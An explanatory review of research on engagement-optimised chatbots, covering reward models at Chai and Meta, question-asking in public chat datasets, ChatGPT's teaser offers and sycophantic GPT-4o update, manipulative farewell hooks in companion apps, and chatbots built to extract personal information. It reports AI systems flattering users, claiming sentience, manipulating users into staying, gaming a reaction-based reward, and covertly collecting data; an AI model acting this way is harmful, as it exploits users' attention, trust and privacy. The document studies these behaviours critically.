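### Chai: longer conversations or more return visits

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging without retraining them. For each message, the chatbot drafts four replies, and a small reward model trained on past conversations from the app picks the one it predicts will engage the user most. The best version increased the average length of conversations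 by up to 70%.

The company compared three reward models over 30 days. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and the third predicted whether both would happen. The table shows the changes compared with having no reward model:

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
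|---|---|---|
| The user continues | **+23.6%** | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | **+30.3%** |

The model that lengthened conversations the most also improved retention the least, and Chai would have chosen it if it had measured only length. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows how the two metrics can diverge in this way, since some replies may keep people typing without making them want to return. Pressing the button for a new reply is also a small complaint, so a model that leads to fewer presses partly reflects what users think of the chatbot.

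Users' explicit ratings gave a similar result. A reward model that predicted the top rating of four stars increased conversation length by 1.2%, within the margin of error. One that predicted at least two stars increased it by 8.7%. Avoiding bad replies seems to have lengthened conversations more than aiming for top-rated ones.

Coming back to a chatbot for a month is stronger evidence of value than having a longer conversation, because people probably wouldn't keep returning to one that gave them nothing. But someone who relies too much on a companion chatbot would also come back, and Irvine and colleagues didn't ask whether users were better off.

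They also don't report how often the chatbots asked questions. Selecting among drafts could have changed this a great deal by itself. If a quarter of drafts end with a question and the reward model always scores those highest, at least one of the four drafts will end with a question 68% of the time. The share of replies ending with a question would then rise from 25% to 68% without any change to the chatbot itself.

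### A metric that reduced the number of questions

A different team at Meta did report what happened to questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the company's general assistant to earn "Love" reactions, a heart emoji users can attach to a reply. They chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a reward model to predict the reactions, then trained two versions of the assistant with different weights on the reward model's score, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

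In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the lower weight increased Love reactions by 9.7% and the higher weight by 28%. Both versions ended replies with follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often as the original. They also said goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7% of the original assistant's replies, but in 2.0% and 2.8% of theirs. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

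Han and colleagues trace this to the data. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The assistant therefore earned more reward by closing the conversation than by asking another question, even though the team had chosen hearts as the signal because they were connected with return visits. Some companion apps do the opposite and try to keep the conversation going when users say goodbye.

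Hearts also measure engagement, so rewarding engagement doesn't always make a chatbot ask more questions. The effect depends on which behaviour the company counts and when in a conversation that behaviour tends to happen. Chai rewards continued conversation, which should favour questions because they invite replies, but the company hasn't published a count that would test this.

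## Conversation records: what general chatbots ask and what their makers say they optimise

Microsoft, Chai and Meta have published engagement targets for some of their chatbots. The makers of general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude say they aim for something other than engagement, and they rarely publish their training rewards. But large numbers of conversations with general chatbots are public, so we can see what the chatbots ask and how users respond.

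### What chatbots ask

Borah and colleagues collected questions from four public sets of conversations. In three of them, WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, people talk to language models. In the fourth, OASST1, volunteers wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's replies.

A question mark doesn't always mean that a chatbot is asking its user something. It may be writing a quiz or a scene in a play. A program first picked out about 310,000 possible questions, then the language model GPT-5 mini read each one in context, discarded about a quarter, and classified the rest. The main types are below, with invented examples for a user who wants to start running:

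| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | Information gap | What would tell you that the plan is working? |
| Curious | Explanation | Why did you give up running last time? |
| Curious | Broadening | What other sports might suit you? |
| Curious | Reflection | What makes you think running is the best choice? |
| Curious | Perspective | How would your family feel about early runs? |
| Curious | Hypothetical | What if you could train only once a week? |
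| Not curious | Request for context | Have you ever injured a knee? |
| Not curious | Clarification | What do you mean by "fit"? |
| Not curious | Task management | Do you want the plan as a table? |
| Not curious | Engagement maintenance | Shall I go on? |
| Problematic | Privacy probing | What is your home address? |
| Problematic | Steering | Surely you agree that running is best? |

Three people checked a sample of the labels, and agreed with GPT-5 mini 92% of the time on whether a question was curious.

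These types depend on what a question invites the user to do, not on how the chatbot uses the reply. "Why did you give up running last time?" counts as curious even if the chatbot asks it only because the subject keeps people typing, then ignores the answer. We therefore can't use the share of curious questions to work out how many questions serve engagement.

| Dataset | Questions to the user | Curious questions | Share |
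|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 50,989 | 19,755 | 39% |
| ShareGPT | 21,462 | 6,190 | 29% |
| OASST1 (replies written by people) | 3,116 | 876 | 28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 159,918 | 33,938 | 21% |

The paper's abstract gives the share as 17–28% of all questions, but the paper's counts give 17–26% if we include the quiz items and other text that GPT-5 mini discarded, and 21–39% if we exclude them.

The volunteers who played the assistant in OASST1 asked curious questions about as often as the models in ShareGPT. Nobody was training the volunteers to maximise a reward, so we don't need a chatbot's objective to explain a share of this size.

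The share of the chatbot's questions that were curious varied widely with the subject of the conversation. In WildChat, it was about 70% when the user had just made an argument and 61% when the user had raised something academic. The share also differed by model, at 54% for GPT-4 and 20% for a small Llama 2 model, though different people used these models for different things. All the models that the researchers compare by name are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026.

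### What users write next

Suppose a user asks why Rome fell, and the chatbot asks which explanation they find most convincing. If the user replies with a long, thoughtful message, the question may have prompted it, or the user may usually write that way.

To reduce this problem, Borah and colleagues paired each curious question with an ordinary one from the same family of models and on the same broad topic. They chose pairs in which the user's previous message and the conversation so far were as similar as possible, then compared what the two users wrote next.

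GPT-5 mini rated users as expressing curiosity more often after the assistant asked a curious question, by about 12 percentage points in WildChat, 14 in ShareGPT and 10 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The difference in OASST1 was only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. In the three sets with real chatbots, users also wrote 3 to 11 more words in their next message, but they didn't consistently ask more questions. The share of these messages containing a question rose by 2 points in WildChat and fell by 3.5 in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

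The paired conversations still differed before the chatbot asked anything. In WildChat, the replies containing curious questions were longer by 0.81 standard deviations, and the users who received them had already used more words associated with reasoning, by 0.27 standard deviations. Statisticians often want such differences to be below 0.1. The researchers adjusted the word counts for these differences, but not GPT-5 mini's judgements.

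The chatbot may also have been responding to the user's curiosity. The rise in reasoning words after a curious question was largest among the third of users who had used the most such words beforehand, and small or inconsistent among the rest. Borah and colleagues suggest that the questions amplify an existing interest, but interested users might have gone on writing in the same way without the questions.

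The researchers followed some conversations for five more user messages, using a different model to judge curiosity and a broader definition of it. Users who had received a curious question were curious less often than the others in the first three messages, but 1.4 points more often in the fifth. The researchers call the late rise encouraging, but each of these differences is small enough to be due to chance.

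### An answer or a question?

Borah and colleagues also asked people what they would prefer. They showed them messages from the four datasets, each with three possible replies: a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curious question. The final analysis included 50 people, who judged 230 items.

They most often preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural. They were more open to questions when the user wanted advice or help with creative work or research than when the user wanted something explained. Questions that prompted reflection or opened up new possibilities did best, and questions about causes did worst.

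The participants picked the curious question more often when the researchers asked which reply would make them more curious or more likely to continue. Because the survey question combined curiosity with wanting to continue, an operator that wants longer sessions and a teacher who wants curious pupils would both welcome that result. A reply can also make people want to continue even though they would have preferred a different one.

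The study probably makes questions look somewhat less welcome than they are. Participants had to choose between an answer and a question, while real chatbots often give an answer and then ask something. The direct answer was also always the first option, which may be why some people picked it. On the other hand, judging a question about somebody else's career takes less effort than answering one about your own.

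The researchers then counted a curious question as useful if at least two-thirds of its judges thought it would arouse curiosity and was acceptable to ask, and didn't find it a burden. Of 93 questions, 18 passed, 39 clearly failed and the judges were split on the other 36.

### Delusions and long conversations

Some conversations go on far longer than is good for the user. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, as reported by the users or their families. All the logs they kept for the study showed signs of delusion. They described 28 things a user or chatbot might do, and had the model Gemini 3 mark which ones applied to each message.

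More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation. Moore and colleagues caution that such messages could be either a cause or a result of excessive use.

For example, a user who is already attached to a chatbot may talk to it for hours and draw affectionate replies from it. Length alone can also produce a link. If every message had a 1% chance of declaring love, regardless of anything else, about 10% of ten-message conversations would contain a declaration, compared with about 87% of 200-message ones. The sample also leaves out people who had affectionate conversations with a chatbot and came to no harm.

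The researchers had only the logs, but an operator could test whether claims of sentience lengthen conversations by removing those claims from the replies that a random half of its users receive.

A correlation of this kind can still affect a chatbot's training. A reward model like Chai's, which predicts whether the user will continue, could learn from such logs to score affectionate replies highly, whether or not they cause people to stay. A chatbot optimised for those scores would then produce more affectionate replies.

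### ChatGPT's closing offers

In September 2025, The Atlantic reported that ChatGPT was ending replies with offers to do more. Sample replies on OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the page announcing a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model, still did so on 3 March 2026. Asked about the biggest baseball signing of the winter, the new model answers at length, then offers to explain why the off-season "felt quieter than expected". The older model's reply, which OpenAI shows for comparison, also ends with an offer.

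In another sample reply, the new model asks a useful question. A user wants help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance, and the model asks about the distance and the type of bow because it needs both for the calculation. By contrast, if the baseball fan says yes, the model learns only that the fan wants to keep reading.

A few days later, users complained on Reddit about a more manipulative kind of offer. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* quotes a reply about the wolf cut, a shaggy hairstyle, that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" without saying what the mistake was. Such teasers resemble curiosity, but they serve to make the user curious, not to help the chatbot learn anything.

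OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…", according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The note doesn't explain where the phrasing came from.

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a user's blog post from the same month, reports a test of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that an operator places before a conversation, usually hidden from the user. The author sent the models ordinary requests with no system prompt and used another model to help sort the 864 replies. None contained a teaser, and neither did any of 450 replies to "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website.

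Plain offers of further help were common, however:

| Model | Replies | Replies with a plain offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57% |
| GPT-5.3 chat | 126 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6% |

The author could still get teasers from ChatGPT on 16 March but not on 17 March. The timing of complaints suggests that the teasers had also appeared in several ChatGPT models at about the same time. The author infers that a change to ChatGPT's system prompt caused the teasers and that another change removed them.

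This is plausible, and a small pilot by Borah and colleagues supports it. They gave GPT-5 mini 80 messages under different instructions. It asked a curious question in 1% of its replies when told to answer directly, and in 84% when encouraged to be curious. An operator can therefore change how often a chatbot asks questions by rewriting a few lines of its instructions, without retraining it.

OpenAI went further on 5 May 2026, when it replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with a model that asks "fewer unnecessary follow-up questions", according to its *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). The company gives no figures for this change or the one in March, so outsiders would have to repeat the blogger's test to measure either one.

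OpenAI has added other ways to prompt the next exchange. In October, it began testing a feature in Codex, its coding agent, that suggests the user's next message in the text box. It also began letting "dots", its always-on agents, text their owners with updates that may be relevant. Counting only the questions at the end of ChatGPT's replies would miss both features.

### What the companies say they optimise

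In August 2025, a month before The Atlantic's report, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

In the same statement, the company says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are also an engagement metric, though probably a better one than session length. The statement doesn't say whether they affect training or the company only monitors them.

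OpenAI also wanted ChatGPT to ask more questions in some cases. If someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, the company thinks ChatGPT should help them think it through, partly by asking questions. Participants in Borah and colleagues' study were also more open to questions when a user wanted advice.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude criticises technology that serves people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they improve our lives and not because we feel compelled to. The company uses the document in training, but a statement of aims isn't a reward function, and training may not achieve those aims.

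OpenAI has described in more detail one case in which its training went wrong. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release, and explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

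A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the reward. OpenAI trains its models on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

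The episode suggests that, in a real product, user ratings can contribute to the kind of problem Williams and colleagues found in simulations, although the ratings were only one signal among many.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

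According to the account, OpenAI also looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and "usage patterns" in such tests. Engagement could therefore influence which model is released even if it is not used in training, much as selection changed the audience of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site.

### Where did the offers come from?

People have proposed several explanations for ChatGPT's closing offers, and each predicts something different:

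| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| An engagement target | Offers that hold back part of the answer, and more of them when a user seems about to leave |
| Raters who like offers of help | Higher ratings for the same reply when it ends with an offer |
| Imitation of text on the web | Offers in the model before any training on ratings, and similar rates at different companies |
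| The operator's instructions | Offers that disappear along with the system prompt |

Imitation is the weakest of these explanations on its own. The web is full of headlines that hide the interesting part, and any model trained on it can produce them. But the eight models in the blogger's test presumably learned from much the same web text, and they made plain offers at rates from 6% to 71%. Later training probably explains much of the difference. Imitation also can't explain why teasers would vanish from the ChatGPT website overnight.

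Raters could well be responsible for the plain offers. An offer at the end of a complete answer takes a second to read and makes the reply look generous. Unlike a clarifying question, it doesn't delay the answer, so raters who dislike clarifying questions may still like offers. But ratings don't always encourage these endings, since training on heart reactions made Meta's assistant ask fewer follow-up questions.

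Rater preferences are a less convincing explanation for the teasers. Someone who asks about a haircut would want to know about the mistake that ruins it, so a rater would presumably prefer a reply that describes the mistake to one that withholds it. The teaser would score higher on a count of further messages, because the user has to write again to learn what the mistake is.

The system prompt may explain how the teasers got into ChatGPT's replies, but not why anyone chose that prompt. Somebody at OpenAI may have asked for livelier endings without expecting teasers. Or the company may have tested several prompts on small groups of users and kept one that did well on usage, in which case the teasers would have come from an engagement metric, though there is no public evidence of such a test. OpenAI's quick response to the complaints is only weak evidence against a deliberate plan, because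 a company that cared solely about engagement would also remove something that annoyed people enough to drive them away.

Outsiders can partly distinguish between these explanations. They can accept many offers and check how often the extra material belonged in the original answer. They can also compare conversations in which the user does and doesn't say "thanks, that's all" to see whether the phrase makes offers more frequent, just as some companion apps try more often to keep people talking when they say goodbye.

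OpenAI could settle much more of the question from its own records. It could use each of its reward signals separately to score thousands of replies with and without their closing offers, and see which signals score replies higher with the offers. It could also run the same test on a copy of the model from before its training on ratings. If the offers came from the system prompt, OpenAI's records of the tests behind that prompt would show which numbers it compared.

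### What advertising makes worth knowing

When an operator sells advertising, facts about a user can be worth money even if they don't help the user or lengthen the conversation. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see. In April 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in Australia, New Zealand and Canada to people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, but not to those on its more expensive plans.

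Suppose the fitness assistant can show one advertisement. An ad for running shoes earns 3 cents if the user's knee is healthy, an ad for knee braces earns 10 cents if it is injured, and the wrong ad earns nothing. If the chance of injury is 30% and the assistant doesn't ask about the knee, its best choice is to advertise braces, which earns 0.3 × 10 = 3 cents on average. If it asks first, it earns an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1 cents, so asking is worth 2.1 cents.

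An assistant that served only the user would also ask about the knee, but once the exercise plan was settled, it would have no reason to ask whether the user already owns a knee brace or how much they would pay for one. Those answers affect which advertisement will earn the most, but not the plan.

A chatbot has this incentive only if advertising revenue affects its reward. If a separate system picks the advertisements and the company keeps revenue out of the chatbot's training, asking about knee braces doesn't raise the chatbot's reward. The company still gains from the answers, and can get more of them by changing the system prompt or by selecting models whose conversations happen to reveal more about users.

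A chatbot that asks fewer questions doesn't necessarily use less information about its users, because it may get that information elsewhere. The model that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 asks fewer follow-up questions and makes more use of past chats, files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. In one of OpenAI's published samples, a user asks which new tea place to try, and the reply draws on the tea house they often visit and their dislike of sugary drinks. OpenAI presents this use of information as a way to give better answers, and in this sample it does.

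ChatGPT introduced advertising gradually, so researchers could test whether it affects what ChatGPT asks. They could collect conversations from Free users in Australia, New Zealand and Canada before and after April 2026, and compare them with conversations from countries that had no advertisements in either period. If advertising influenced the questions, those about budgets, brands and planned purchases should have become more common only in the three countries with advertisements. OpenAI also replaced the default model less than three weeks after the advertisements began, but it did so for all users, so the comparison could still work.

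## Experiments with people: how users respond to a chatbot's questions and hooks

Researchers can use experiments to test whether a chatbot's question keeps users talking, by choosing at random who gets the question. Conversation records can't show this, because users who were asked a question might have written again anyway.

An engagement metric would reward questions because a question calls for an answer, and ignoring one can feel rude. Suppose a user writes back 80% of the time after an ordinary reply and 90% of the time after one that ends with a question. On average, the user will send 0.8/0.2 = 4 more messages to a chatbot that never asks anything, and 0.9/0.1 = 9 more to one that always does. Training that rewards the number of messages would therefore strongly favour questions, even though each one makes only a small difference, and it would do so whatever the user thought of them.

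### How many questions people enjoy

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, built versions of a small chatbot that differed in how often they asked questions. People recruited online played an invented character, chatted with one version for six turns and then rated it. More than 100 people rated each version. The ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 4, and each is uncertain by about 0.1:

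| Share of replies with a question | How much people enjoyed the chat | How well the chatbot seemed to listen |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.84 | 3.10 |
| 17% | 2.88 | 3.14 |
| 49% | 2.88 | **3.24** |
| 66% | **2.99** | 3.11 |
| 80% | 2.87 | 2.94 |
| Almost 100% | 2.74 | 3.00 |

The chatbot version rated most enjoyable asked questions in 66% of its replies, and the one rated the best listener did so in 49%, so a designer's choice between them would depend on which quality they wanted. Both rates are well above the 29% in the human conversations used for training. But the differences in ratings were small, and people also found the two versions that asked the most questions more repetitive, which may explain part of the fall in their ratings.

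When a version of the chatbot almost always asked a question, only 11.9% of people said it asked about them too much. See and colleagues warn that people may tolerate fewer questions in real life, because the task told participants to get to know each other.

Abigail See later co-led a Stanford team that entered a chatbot called Chirpy Cardinal in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for universities to build engaging social chatbots. Hundreds of thousands of Alexa users took part. According to Stanford HAI's *How to Create Better Chatbot Conversations* (2021), some told Chirpy off for asking too many questions. Chirpy also pushed people into talking about films because it was good at that subject. The average conversation lasted about two minutes, though 10% of users chatted for more than ten. The team then studied how a chatbot could let users take the lead instead of behaving "like an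 interrogator".

### Hooks at the moment of goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a companion chatbot before they close it, which gives the app a sign that they are about to leave and a chance to prolong the conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of records, and in more than half of some groups of long conversations.

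The researchers then audited six apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked whether each reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used emotional manipulation. The average for all six is 31%.

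Most of the manipulative replies don't look like curiosity. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. About 15% of the manipulative replies hinted at something the user would miss, so users got such a hint after roughly 6% of all goodbyes in the five apps.

We can't tell from the audit whether engagement targets caused these replies. Chai's developers have published a method for choosing replies that keep people talking, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else.

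They also ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative ones based on the audit. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and the chatbot's reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app:

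| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | **98** | **3.6** | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | **74** |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

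The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, comes from the "one more thing" reply. The figure is so large partly because people who got a friendly farewell instead hardly ever wrote again. People who got the hook stayed about 80 seconds longer, and some of their extra messages just asked what the "one more thing" was.

Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity statistically explained part of the effect of "one more thing" on time, messages and words. For all five manipulative replies, anger explained part of the increase in messages and words but not the extra time, perhaps because angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Enjoyment did not explain any of these increases.

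This evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence that the hooks work, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. People also rated their feelings after deciding whether to stay, so someone who stayed might conclude that they must have been curious.

In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so the chatbot didn't need to build a relationship first.

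Many people kept writing while still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user answered politely. One person reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

The hook works by exploiting the user's curiosity and doesn't require the chatbot to be curious. Jessie sent the same sentence to everyone in that group, whatever they had talked about, and gained no information by sending it. By contrast, XiaoIce changed the subject with a bored user partly to learn what the user liked. With a fixed hook, any information-seeking is more likely to come from the operator, which could test several farewells and keep the one that holds people longest.

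Users would probably punish an operator for the cruder of these tricks. People who read that the chatbot needed the user, or had grabbed their arm, were much more inclined to quit and to warn others about the app. "One more thing" did not significantly increase either tendency, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. An operator that monitored both engagement and complaints could therefore drop the other hooks and keep "One more thing", the most effective one.

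The experiment didn't measure trust. Participants also judged an invented app from a single exchange, so their stated intentions are only a rough guide to whether real users would leave.

### Getting people to reveal personal information

Other chatbots do ask for information, but for the benefit of someone other than the user. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, made by pairing each of three language models with each of four sets of instructions. One set produced an ordinary assistant. The other three were designed to collect personal details by asking openly, by helping first and then asking, or by being sociable and supportive. Participants learned the real purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

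All three inquisitive types got more personal details than the ordinary assistant, which got almost none. Those that asked openly or helped first got the most, in similar amounts. But people found their questions less relevant, saw them as a greater privacy risk and more often admitted giving false answers, and one participant said it felt like being interrogated.

The sociable chatbots got fewer details than the other two inquisitive types, but people trusted them as much as they trusted the ordinary assistant and seldom lied to them. Nobody who used one reported feeling uncomfortable. The paper's abstract calls this approach the most effective, which is true only if the operator values trust and honest answers as well as the amount of data.

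The count of details includes false ones, so the sociable chatbots probably trailed by less in the amount of true information they collected. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of false details, mostly by comparing what people told the chatbot with their profiles on the recruitment site. Of the people who gave them, 33 had talked to a chatbot that asked openly or helped first, and four to a sociable one.

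People also reveal more in conversation than on a form. Zhan and colleagues found that 24% of people disclosed something on a voluntary form that promised a more personalised chat, compared with over 90% of those who talked to an inquisitive chatbot.

The chatbots in this trial followed instructions and earned no reward for the information they collected. Other researchers have trained a chatbot to collect information for its operator, though they tested it mostly on simulated customers. If a company rewarded a chatbot for both the information it collected and its users' ratings, the training might well favour a sociable manner, because users would give lower ratings to more obvious attempts to get information.

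### Questions that help

People also value questions that help a chatbot give them a better answer. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss a health question of their own with two chatbots, in random order. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version of it that Google had trained and instructed to ask about the user's circumstances, such as whether they had recently had an infection.

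Participants found the second chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation. Their conversations with it were also longer, averaging 4.5 turns instead of 3.7. The increase came from people who wanted to know what was causing their symptoms, whose conversations lasted 5.0 turns instead of 3.3. Conversations on other subjects did not differ significantly in length. This makes sense if people answer questions when the answers matter, because the cause of a symptom often depends on details that only the patient knows.

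In this case, an engagement metric would have favoured the chatbot that people found more helpful. But participants had no clear preference when asked which one they would want next time. Sayres and colleagues didn't measure participants' health or whether they made better decisions about it. The second chatbot also displayed its questions and answers in separate columns, which may partly explain its higher ratings. In an earlier round of interviews, only one person in ten directly answered the questions of a similar chatbot that mixed them into its answers. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical.

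Writing experiments give some evidence about the finished document as well as the conversation. In Wu and colleagues' study, 57% of people who wrote with the trained chatbot gave their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model, although the writers were rating their own work. People using the trained chatbot also finished sooner, so a metric based on time spent would have ranked the original model higher.

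*DiscoverLLM* (2026) reports a similar study of a chatbot trained to help people work out what they want. The 75 participants wrote a story, a poem or an essay. Of those who used the trained chatbot, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for a version that was only given instructions. If the three groups were the same size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. The trained chatbot's users were also more satisfied with their writing and spent less time on it.

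### When people stop checking the answer

A chatbot's questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to each make three everyday decisions with an assistant's help. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone received one correct answer and two that broke a stated requirement.

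In one task, the user needed a smart lock within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. The faulty answer followed their preference but suggested a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | **76%** |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | **52%** |

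People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they accepted more of the assistant's faulty answers. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They may have assumed the assistant had got that part right because they had just told it what they wanted.

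Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers matched people's preferences when the assistant had asked about them and followed randomly chosen preferences when it hadn't. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable answer.

Two-thirds of the answers were faulty, which is probably far more than most people encounter. At that rate, the questions lead people to accept about 5 more correct answers and 9 more faulty ones for every 100 they receive. If only one answer in ten were faulty and people behaved the same way, they would accept about 13 more correct answers and one more faulty one. The value of the questions would then depend mainly on how much harm that one mistake does.

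### What people like, what keeps them talking and what benefits them

An operator that replaced its engagement metric with a satisfaction survey would avoid only some of these problems. People enjoyed the conversation equally with and without "one more thing", so enjoyment ratings would give the operator no reason to add or remove the hook. Zheng and colleagues' clarifying questions would raise satisfaction scores, but the scores wouldn't reflect that people had accepted more mistakes. Asking people to choose between replies, as Borah and colleagues did, has a similar limitation, because the reply people like best isn't necessarily the one that helps them most.

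To find out whether a question helps people, an operator has to measure something outside the conversation, such as whether the lock arrived on time. This takes longer than counting messages, and many conversations have no obvious outcome to measure.

Users can't always identify manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people 11 conversations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants noticed intrusions on privacy and signs of a commercial agenda, but they often took flattery and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour. Most resisted manipulation when they recognised it, though a few preferred the manipulative reply because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants also disagreed about whether the company, the model or the user was responsible. An operator that relies on complaints will therefore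 hear less about the kinds of manipulation that users consider normal.

### Short sessions, paid participants and scripted behaviour

Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour, so they can't show how people respond to the same behaviour every day. None measured whether people came back. Someone who hears "one more thing" every evening might learn to ignore it, or might get into the habit of staying. People might also tire of a health chatbot's questions by the tenth conversation.

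Most participants were also paid. This could make a hook look weaker than it is, because people who earn money by completing studies have a reason to finish quickly, or stronger, because they may think replying is part of the job. De Freitas and colleagues paid people for extra minutes but didn't tell them beforehand, so the bonus can't explain why they stayed.

Researchers wrote the manipulative chatbots' replies or instructions, so the experiments show how such behaviour affects people, but not that training for engagement produces it. To test that, researchers could train one copy of a chatbot to prolong conversations and another to help users reach their goals, then let volunteers use one or the other for a month. If the first copy learned to withhold information or ask needless questions, its training reward would probably be the cause.

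Researchers would also need to measure how people responded to the hooks, not just count them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of changing people's views on public policy, finance or health, and in one condition also told it to use manipulative techniques. How often the model used these techniques didn't consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The results also varied between countries and subjects, so a hook that has little effect on Americans choosing a smart lock might work much better on people elsewhere who are worried about their health.
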